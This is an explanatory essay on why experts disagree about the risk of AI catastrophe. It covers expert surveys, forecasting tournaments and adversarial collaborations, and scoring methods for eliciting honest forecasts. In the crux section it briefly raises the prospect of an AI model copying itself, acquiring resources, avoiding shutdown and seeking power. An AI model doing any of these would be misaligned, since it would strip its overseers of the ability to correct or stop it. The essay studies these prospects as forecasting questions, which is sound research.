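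Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith found clearer differences in an older study of nuclear waste, *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), which surveyed 1,011 American scientists and engineers. Whatever their field, scientists in universities and in state or local government tended to see greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants. Life scientists also saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers, and wanted stricter environmental management.

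The differences between fields may arise because biologists and physicists learn to look for different kinds of harm. As for the differences between employers, working for a nuclear laboratory may make people comfortable with nuclear waste, or people who are already comfortable with it may be more likely to apply. A single survey can't separate these two explanations. The same problem applies to the seven safety researchers in Field's sample. Their jobs depend on AI being dangerous, but most people who didn't think it was dangerous would never have applied.

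### Who gains from a high or a low number

AI company staff have the most obvious financial interest in a low estimate, since many own shares that could lose value if governments restricted AI. Some still give high estimates. For example, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

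In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many signatories would probably lose money if their own company slowed down alone, but they might lose much less if every company did. They asked for the means to slow AI rather than for a slowdown, so people with quite different estimates could sign. Resigning and giving up shares, as Coxon did, is better evidence of a sincere belief than signing.

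Coxon's resignation also prompted people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give warnings of their own, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). They are unlikely to have all become worried in the same week. If many already had the same fears but kept quiet, public statements from before September 2026 understate how worried company staff were.

High estimates can also help a company by impressing investors. The Attack Surface, a newsletter on AI risk, acknowledges that companies have "every incentive to exaggerate". After interviewing 25 researchers at leading companies and universities, its author still concludes that it is no longer safe to dismiss self-improving AI as hype. The university researchers have less to gain from the hype, although many work in a field that has profited greatly from it.

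Safety researchers get jobs and grants because funders believe AI could be dangerous. Their critics often work on problems such as bias or misinformation and compete with them for money and attention. O'Donovan and colleagues, who study present-day risks, urge policymakers to work on those risks instead of speculating about future ones. Field, who had a fellowship in AI safety, concludes that experts should learn more about AI safety. We would expect these recommendations from people in their jobs, though both may be right.

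Investors could gain from either hype or reassurance, but none of these surveys covers them. The surveys also don't break down estimates by who funds a researcher's work, or track researchers as they change jobs. Such data would help show whether researchers choose employers that fit their existing views or form views that serve their interests.

### When forecasts and preferences come apart

Asking experts separately what a policy would do and whether they support it gives a more direct view of the link. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* for six policies that might help the United States adapt to AI. They asked economists, AI professionals, skilled forecasters and members of the public to estimate how each policy would affect GDP growth and the share of adults working or looking for work, and to say whether the government should adopt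 it.

The table gives economists' median forecasts for 2030 for four of the policies. Where there are two figures, one assumes very rapid progress in AI and the other doesn't.

| Policy | Effect on labour participation (percentage points) | Effect on annual GDP growth (percentage points) | Economists in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | +0.5 to +1 | +0.1 to +0.2 | 71.8% |
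| Expanded unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62.3% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | −2 | 0 | 37.4% |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | +1 to +2 | 0 | 13.7% |

Economists expected the job guarantee to raise labour participation more than any other policy, but very few supported it. They expected a universal basic income to lower participation, yet nearly three times as many supported it. Most favoured unemployment insurance, which they expected to improve neither measure.

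These preferences needn't be irrational. A job guarantee raises participation almost by definition, and an economist can accept that while doubting that the jobs would be worth what they cost. Unemployment insurance exists to protect people's incomes, so many supporters don't judge it by its effect on GDP. A forecast only determines a preference if it covers what the person cares about.

The results also count against strong motivated reasoning. Economists who let their preferences decide their forecasts would have predicted poor results for the job guarantee and good results for unemployment insurance. The economists also distinguished what they wanted from what would happen, since their median estimate of the chance that a universal basic income would become law by the end of 2026 was below 1%. But these figures describe the whole group, and the 13.7% who supported a job guarantee may have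 been the ones who expected the most from it. In that case, forecasts and preferences would still be correlated among individuals.

The median respondent in every group that Karger and colleagues surveyed expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Yet 57.1% of the public supported a job guarantee, more than four times the share among economists. This suggests that the difference in support comes from values or judgments about policy rather than from general expectations about the economy.

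Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba (1998) had found something similar among economists. For *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, they surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American universities, asking for numerical estimates of economic effects, opinions on policy proposals, and views on questions of value, such as how to weigh equality against efficiency. The economists' policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates or political party.

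A weak link between economists' estimates and their positions fits poorly with both simple explanations, that they base their positions mainly on their estimates or that they bend their estimates to fit their positions. Either should produce a strong link. Some of the weakness may come from noise, though, because a person's best guess at a technical quantity can vary more from day to day than their values do.

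All of this concerns the economy, and catastrophe may be different. Economists can support unemployment insurance that does nothing for GDP because they value something else it does. People would have fewer other reasons to support a pause in AI development that did nothing to prevent a catastrophe, although it might protect some jobs or restrain companies they distrust. Anyone who would still want the pause after learning that it left the risk unchanged must want it for another reason like these, whatever probability of catastrophe they state.

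## What forecasting tournaments and panels show

People can answer a survey question about extinction in a few seconds without having to defend the number. In forecasting tournaments, participants write out their reasons, argue with people who disagree, and can win money for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. If high and low estimates of AI risk were mostly slogans or careless guesses, they should move closer together in tournaments.

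### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats, according to a summary that the institute wrote with Bridget Williams. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), the institute's research director describes four stages:

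1. Everyone made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers combined the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

Participants voted for the teammates who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers also offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, because no one could be paid for correctly forecasting human extinction.

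These were the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | First forecast, made alone | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but in log-odds it fell by only about 18%, from 2.54 to 2.09. Both groups lowered their estimates, so the experts' figure was still about 8 times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start.

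Even this modest narrowing may not be due to persuasion. Karger says news about growing attention to AI safety could have reassured the experts. Dropouts may also have contributed. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

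In some of the debates, participants never discussed the evidence because they disagreed about what counted as evidence. Karger recalls that some experts based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These people also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

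Motivated reasoning could produce this pattern, but so could a consistent theory of the danger. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses humans should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. People can also look for confirmation of a belief they wish were false, so confirmation bias alone doesn't show that anyone's policy preferences shaped their estimates.

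### Who took part, and what else they feared

The tournament results give some support to Heninger's suspicion that a general sense of doom underlies many specific answers. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Some of this correlation is reasonable, since AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and a person who expects governments to handle one danger badly has reason to expect them to handle other dangers badly too.

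Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. General gloom among the experts explains this result less well, since it should have raised their estimate here too. But outlook may matter less when forecasters have records of past events to work from, and there are no comparable records for AI.

Selection probably both widened and narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the tournament report quoted by another commenter. People in that movement have long worried about AI, so this probably raised the experts' median. But three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and some of the most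 worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to take part. Both absences would have made the gap look smaller.

The numbers may also be less meaningful than they look. In a separate survey, members of the public put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, between the two groups' estimates. After the researchers showed them the probabilities of some rare events, their median estimate fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people just chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant "very unlikely" rather than a specific probability they believed.

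When Karger described this result in 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probabilities. If they respond even slightly like the public, part of the gap between 0.38% and 3% could come from how people turn a vague belief into a number.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

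| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. This is some evidence against the idea that experts exaggerate what AI can do to frighten people, at least on near-term questions. It doesn't rule out exaggeration on questions about 2100.

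The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

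Forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks such as extinction. Karger gives a likely reason. He and his colleagues found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made much the same short-range forecasts. If people who disagree about 2100 expect the same things to happen by 2024, the events of 2024 can't show which of them is right.

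### Two months with the other side

The tournament covered dozens of questions, and its debates took place in written comments. In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive method, called adversarial collaboration, on AI alone. In this method, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

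The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap is not evidence about experts in general, but the project does help explain why such a gap persists.

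Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

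The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse so severe that, for example, fewer than a million people remained for a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The groups still disagreed under a milder definition, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, for which the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

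Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were starting to respond to the danger after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. Their estimates included a forecast of policy, so these participants may not have come to think AI itself was any safer.

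Participants in adversarial collaborations often fail to change each other's minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scientists who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. So a lack of change is only weak evidence that politics or money caused the disagreement about AI.

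### The search for a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, mostly questions that events would settle by 2030. To judge a crux, the researchers considered how far each possible answer would move a person's estimate and how likely that answer was. In one of their examples, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The average is

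0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If they expect the evidence to lower their estimate on average, they should lower it now. So a good crux is a question whose answer could change their estimate a lot, in a direction they can't predict.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

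According to Karger, the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. It would raise their risk estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, which would still be far below the concerned group's. Without it, their estimate would hardly change, because they already expected that outcome.

Other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. Concerned participants would learn most from questions about alignment research, and sceptics from questions about new lethal technologies or an AI that harmfully sought power. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes for both. Several cruxes together might explain more than 5% of the gap, but the researchers didn't know how much the answers would overlap.

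Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because respected peers who change their minds must have seen new evidence. It could also reflect a wish to agree with one's own group, and the project couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Different starting points

The groups agreed more about AI's abilities than about its dangers. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

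Sceptics and concerned participants gave much closer estimates for the next thousand years. Sceptics saw a 30% chance, and concerned participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. This question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period, so the longer period may not explain all of the agreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to broader views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on new continents. Starting points this different are hard to reconcile, because moving someone from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't.

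The two sides also disagreed about how far to trust long theoretical arguments. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggests that this disagreement follows from their positions. Sceptics can point to a history without anything like an AI catastrophe, whereas people who predict a break with history have to explain it step by step. Another reader replies that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even if they are necessary.

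But the concerned group didn't accept that they had the burden of proof. They began the summary of their own position with the claim that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". The sceptics left this claim out when they summarised the concerned group's position, although Rosenberg and colleagues say the groups generally understood each other well.

Two people can agree on the probability of every step and still reach opposite conclusions about catastrophe, because they disagree about which outcome depends on several things all happening. Suppose five independent developments each have a 50% chance of going well. The chance that all five go well is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and the chance that all five go badly is the same. The risk of catastrophe is therefore about 3% if catastrophe requires all five to go badly, but about 97% if survival requires all five to go well.

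Motivated reasoning could influence that choice. The reader who distrusts long arguments thinks the concerned group has more reason to be biased, because its members are among the most important people in history if they are right, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimate to 2% or 3%. This seems to understate the superforecasters' incentive to keep their estimates low, since they built their reputations in a field where predicting little change is often right.

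A third reader suggests it would be fairer to test whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they do, they are consistent, even if wrong. If they trust such arguments only about AI, motivated reasoning becomes more likely. The institute lists a similar question for future research. It also wants to study personality, because the sceptics met deadlines more reliably and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experience.

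### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

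| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If two people accept these figures, their estimates for 2100 could differ by at most a factor of five, even if one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for this kind of catastrophe was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%, a factor of nearly six. Different expectations about the next few years of AI are therefore unlikely to explain this gap, especially as the groups' median dates for advanced AI, 2046 and 2060, weren't far apart.

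The 12% from 2022 is also higher than the panel's figure for rapid progress, although AI has advanced much faster since then than either group expected. Experts may have become more confident that society will respond. But the two projects surveyed different experts, and many in the tournament had ties to effective altruism. That difference could account for the lower figure even if every individual had become more worried.

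Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on less extreme questions. Experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, superforecasters gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, by contrast, voters thought extinction more likely than experts did. Whether the public seems more or less alarmed than experts evidently depends on the event and how the question is asked.

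Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In 2022, the less worried participants had been more confident that regulation or collective action would keep people from using dangerous systems. The agreement in 2026 suggests that experts and superforecasters no longer differ much on whether governments will act at all, though they could still disagree about whether such action would work.

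### What survives debate and rewards

The persistence of the gap is evidence that people believe the numbers they state, but weaker evidence than it might seem. The tournament's prizes rewarded persuasion and accurate guesses about other people's forecasts, so they gave only an indirect reason to be honest about extinction. A participant who wanted to influence policy would also have had a good reason to stay to the end, because the organisers were going to publish the medians.

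Participants' behaviour is better evidence of sincerity. Three concerned participants lowered their risk estimates as soon as governments showed interest. A campaigner who had inflated the risk to win regulation would have gained little by lowering it then. Several sceptics said their own low estimates were still worryingly high, which someone trying to prevent regulation would be unlikely to volunteer.

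What people want can shape even their sincere beliefs. If participants' policy preferences had influenced how they judged the arguments, they could have spent 80 hours on the subject, understood the other side and barely changed their estimates. Participants without this bias would have behaved the same way if they had started with very different beliefs. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would at least need to know what the participants wanted done about AI.

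None of the three projects appears to have asked participants whether they favoured a pause, regulation or faster development. Panel members were asked to predict government restrictions on AI releases, not to say whether they supported them. The closest question to policy was in surveys before and after the 2022 tournament, where participants said how they would divide money and researchers among different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, although the superforecasters thought extinction from AI very unlikely. But someone can want more research on a danger and still oppose any restriction on the technology.

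Karger speculates that experts and superforecasters might agree on policies such as making AI developers liable for harm, even if their risk estimates differ by a factor of ten. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". This sceptic thought both probabilities were well above the threshold, C/(rL). If most sceptics thought the same, a very large gap in estimates would produce almost no gap in policy preferences. But these sceptics had volunteered for two months of work on AI risk, and people who dismiss the subject entirely, like the three superforecasters who turned Karger down, may want quite different policies.

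## Paying for honest answers when the event may never be scored

Paying people can give them a reason to say what they believe. This works well on political questions with known answers, but tournament organisers could use payment only indirectly on questions about extinction.

### Payment and the party gap

Americans often answer factual questions along party lines. Pacific Standard's *Democrats and Republicans Are Full of It—and They Know It* describes a survey in which 80% of "strong Republicans" correctly said that unemployment had gone down, while Democrats were much less accurate. Some of this may be expressive responding, which Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) call "cheerleading" in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*.

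Bullock and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments. In the first, one group answered basic political questions. The other group also entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, in which each right answer improved their chances, according to Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013). The raffle shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. In the second, some people could also earn a smaller sum by admitting they didn't know, and the gap shrank by about 80%. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna published a similar finding the same year for questions about the economy.

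Paying for "don't know" helps because people who don't know the answer otherwise lose nothing by cheerleading for their party. Suppose a question has four options and the right one earns $1. Someone with no idea which is right expects 25 cents from any of them, so she may as well pick the one that flatters her party. If "don't know" earns 30 cents, picking the flattering option costs her 5 cents on average.

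Bullock and colleagues conclude that the gulf between the parties "may be more illusory than real". Political scientists still disagree about the part of the gap that remains after people are paid for correct answers. It may not reflect sincere belief, because the payments were small. Suppose a voter thinks her party's favorite answer is 40% likely to be right and the alternative 60% likely. If a correct answer earns $1, giving her party's answer costs her 20 cents on average, which she might be willing to pay.

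The payments may also have changed some sincere answers. A voter who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures can guess that the researchers rely on them, and give the official answer to win the money. So the true share of insincere answers could be higher or lower than 80%.

These voters had little to gain from influencing a survey's results. Many people who state a probability of AI catastrophe hope to affect policy, so paying them for honest answers has less effect, even when the event is easy to score.

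### How a stake in the answer distorts a forecast

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which a forecaster earns the most on average by reporting her true credence. A common one penalises the square of the error. Let p be the forecaster's credence, r the probability she reports, and x the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. She receives −λ(r − x)², where λ sets how much money is at stake. Organisers can add a flat payment so that nobody loses money, and her best report is still r = p.

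Her expected payment is

−λ[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = −λ(r − p)² − λp(1 − p).

She can only influence the first term, which is largest when r = p. Honesty is therefore her best policy.

Now suppose that she wants AI regulated and that a higher number helps her cause. She gains αr from her report, whatever happens later. The best report becomes

r = p + α/(2λ).

If her credence is 5%, λ is 100 and α is 20, she reports 15%. Exaggerating by 10 percentage points lowers her expected payment by 100 × 0.1² = 1 and adds 20 × 0.1 = 2 in influence. The first point is especially worthwhile, since it lowers her expected payment by only 0.01 and adds 0.2 in influence. Raising λ to 1,000 would cut the exaggeration to one point, but no finite λ would eliminate it.

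Someone with an α of −20 gains from a low number and subtracts 10 percentage points from his credence. If his credence is 20%, he reports 10%. If it is 10% or less, he reports zero, because he can't go lower. We can therefore learn very little from a low report about what someone with this motive believes.

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) prove a more general result in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*. In their example, a city asks climate scientists about the risk of extreme weather before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. A scientist whose property would lose value if the city built barriers has a reason to understate the risk, and one with ties to a construction company has a reason to overstate it. No payment scheme with a finite budget can guarantee that the city makes the decision it would make with honest advice.

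The possible distortion grows with the experts' total stake and shrinks as the budget rises. It also depends on how strongly the city reacts to the reports. In the simplest case, where spending rises in proportion to the average reported risk, doubling the strength of the reaction quadruples the possible distortion. Consulting more experts helps if their total stake stays the same. But if each added expert has as much at stake as the others, the total grows in proportion to their number and the advantage disappears.

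Wüthrich and colleagues find that bribes are easier to deal with, because an organiser who pays enough for accuracy can make bribery unprofitable, so nobody offers a bribe. It is harder to pay enough to offset a forecaster's sincere conviction that governments should or shouldn't pause AI.

### Why extinction breaks the formula

All of this assumes that the forecaster collects the payment whatever happens. After human extinction, there is nobody to pay and nobody to spend the money. A forecaster who thinks only about payment will therefore ignore the possibility of extinction, and her expected payment is

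−(1 − p)λr².

The expected payment is largest at r = 0 for any credence below 100%. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely would maximize it by reporting zero, because she is paid only if extinction doesn't happen, and in that case zero scores best.

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives a more ordinary example. A manager wants to know how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay an employee afterwards for an accurate forecast. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the employee does best to say there is no risk.

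If the forecaster also gains αr from a high number, her best report is

r = α/(2λ(1 − p)).

With the same λ and α as before, she would report 10.5% if her credence were 5% and 12.5% if it were 20%, so quadrupling her credence raises her report by only two percentage points. Someone with a credence of 1% and a slightly stronger motive (an α of 25) would report 12.6%, more than the person whose credence is 20%.

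| When the forecaster collects | Credence | Report with no stake in the number | Report if she gains from a high number | Report if she gains from a low number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever happens | 5% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Whatever happens | 20% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Only if humanity survives | 5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Only if humanity survives | 20% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |

If forecasters are paid only when the catastrophe doesn't happen, one with no stake in regulation does best by reporting a probability of zero, as does one who wants to prevent regulation. Any report above zero comes from advocacy for regulation or from something the formula leaves out, such as a wish to be honest.

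Smaller catastrophes cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a forecaster expects to survive, but thinks that money will be worth only a fraction w of its present value to her, because shops are empty or banks have failed. Her best report is then

r = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

If w is 0.1, a forecaster whose credence is 5% would report about 0.5%, and one whose credence is 20% would report 2.4%. Asking about the death of 10% of humanity instead of extinction therefore makes the event easier to count but doesn't make the payments reward honest answers.

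### Reciprocal scoring

One way around the problem is to pay people before anyone knows the outcome, according to how well they predict other forecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a version called reciprocal scoring, which works as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate.
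2. Both teams research the question and submit forecasts.
3. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median.

If the other team is skilled and trying to find the truth, a forecaster's best guess about that team's median forecast is usually the same as her best guess about the truth.

But forecasters can also agree on a wrong answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three forecasters predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say 0 without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize if they all give the same answer. Once everyone expects a particular answer, no one gains by giving a different one. If one forecaster always does the serious work and the others know it, the others can win only by answering 500 million too.

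To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions about the following weeks, on topics such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. They randomly split people into three groups. The first was promised prizes for accuracy, the second prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third a prize draw unrelated to accuracy. The first two groups did about equally well on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, rewarding people for matching the panel worked slightly less well than rewarding accuracy directly.

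This is good evidence that the method makes people work harder, but it is less relevant to honesty about extinction. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters, whose own rewards depended on what really happened, rather than people like themselves. On extinction, neither team would have such a reward. Few participants are also likely to have had political reasons to misreport their beliefs about the weather.

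In a second study, two teams, each with about a dozen skilled forecasters, predicted how 13 COVID-19 policies, including two bundles, would affect American deaths. The teams largely agreed on the ranking of the policies, with a correlation of 0.83, but forecasters who agree can still be far from the truth. The median forecaster expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 by late September.

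In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the average difference was only 15%. Karger and colleagues had chosen this group for its record, yet even some of them sometimes treated predicting others as different from stating a belief.

The method also discourages people from using information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues think large teams can solve this. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But an AI company employee who has seen an unreleased model knows something that outsiders can't look up, and would earn more by ignoring it.

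### When everyone has the same motive

A small change to the earlier formula shows when reciprocal scoring can correct for advocacy. Suppose a forecaster dislikes misreporting, which costs her a(r − p)² in discomfort. She also loses π(r − m)² if her report differs from the other team's median, m, and gains αr from a high number. Her best report is

r = (ap + πm + α/2)/(a + π).

When p is 5%, a is 100, π is 900 and α is 20, she reports 6% if she is the only advocate and the other team's median is 5%. Without the prize for agreement she would have reported 15%, so the prize cuts her exaggeration from 10 percentage points to 1.

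Now suppose that everyone on both teams has the same credence and the same motive. Each person expects the other team to exaggerate too, so r equals m, and the formula becomes

r = p + α/(2a).

Everyone reports 15%, and π no longer appears in the formula. A larger prize doesn't change the reports, because exaggerating no longer reduces anyone's agreement with the other team. If everyone gains from a low number instead, both teams report zero.

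The prize can even lead an otherwise honest forecaster to misreport her belief. A neutral forecaster who believes the probability is 5% but expects the other team's median to be 15% would report 14%. If she expected a median of zero, she would report 0.5%. On a panel where most people want a pause, or most oppose one, the prize could therefore pull dissenters' reports towards the shared bias. Choosing teams with different policy preferences would help only if neither team could guess how the other would exaggerate.

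### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method in which each person gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. It rewards people with a high score when their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose a survey asks whether the risk of extinction from AI is above 10%. On average, people predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. "Yes" scores ln(30/20) = 0.41, and "no" scores ln(70/80) = −0.13. This scoring rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is above 10% will usually expect more "yes" answers than a sceptic will, and so will expect the group to underestimate how many people say yes.

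Campaigners could take advantage of this. Suppose some of those who believe "no" agree to say "yes", so the share answering "yes" rises to 45%, while the average prediction of that share rises only to 25%. "Yes" now scores ln(45/25) = 0.59, more than before. A campaign for "no" would work the same way.

Prelec's method has an impressive record in experiments, although most of them didn't really test the scoring. Lehmann found that researchers usually tell people that honest answers will earn them the most, without explaining how. In an experiment by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people donating real money gave away 44% of their earnings, while people asked only what they would donate said 77%. When the researchers told people that truthful answers would maximise their payment, the stated figure fell to 47%.

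Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee got a weaker result when students voted on donations to public goods. Around 40% voted yes when the donation was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. Promising a reward for honesty lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%, and it worked only for women and inexperienced participants.

These experiments suggest that the promise can reduce exaggeration, at least among people who trust the researchers. AI experts might look up the formula and find that the promise holds only if everyone else is honest too. One experiment by Weaver and Prelec gives more direct evidence for the scoring itself, because people saw their scores but got no promise, and their answers still became more accurate as the survey went on. But the survey asked which names people recognised, including some the researchers had made up, so nobody had a political reason to lie.

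Peer prediction, a related method, did worse in a game that Lehmann describes. Players could earn more by coordinating on false reports than by telling the truth, and they quickly learned to coordinate. A comparison group that received flat pay reported more truthfully.

### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that can settle without anyone learning the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If that chance is 5%, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average.

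The final forecast then takes the place of the true outcome. Suppose the forecast stood at 5% when a participant arrived, and she raised it to 8%. If the final forecast is 10%, she earns money for moving it in the right direction, and if it is 4%, she loses money. The last few participants, whom nobody can identify in advance, receive a flat fee because the final forecaster hasn't had enough new information to judge them fairly.

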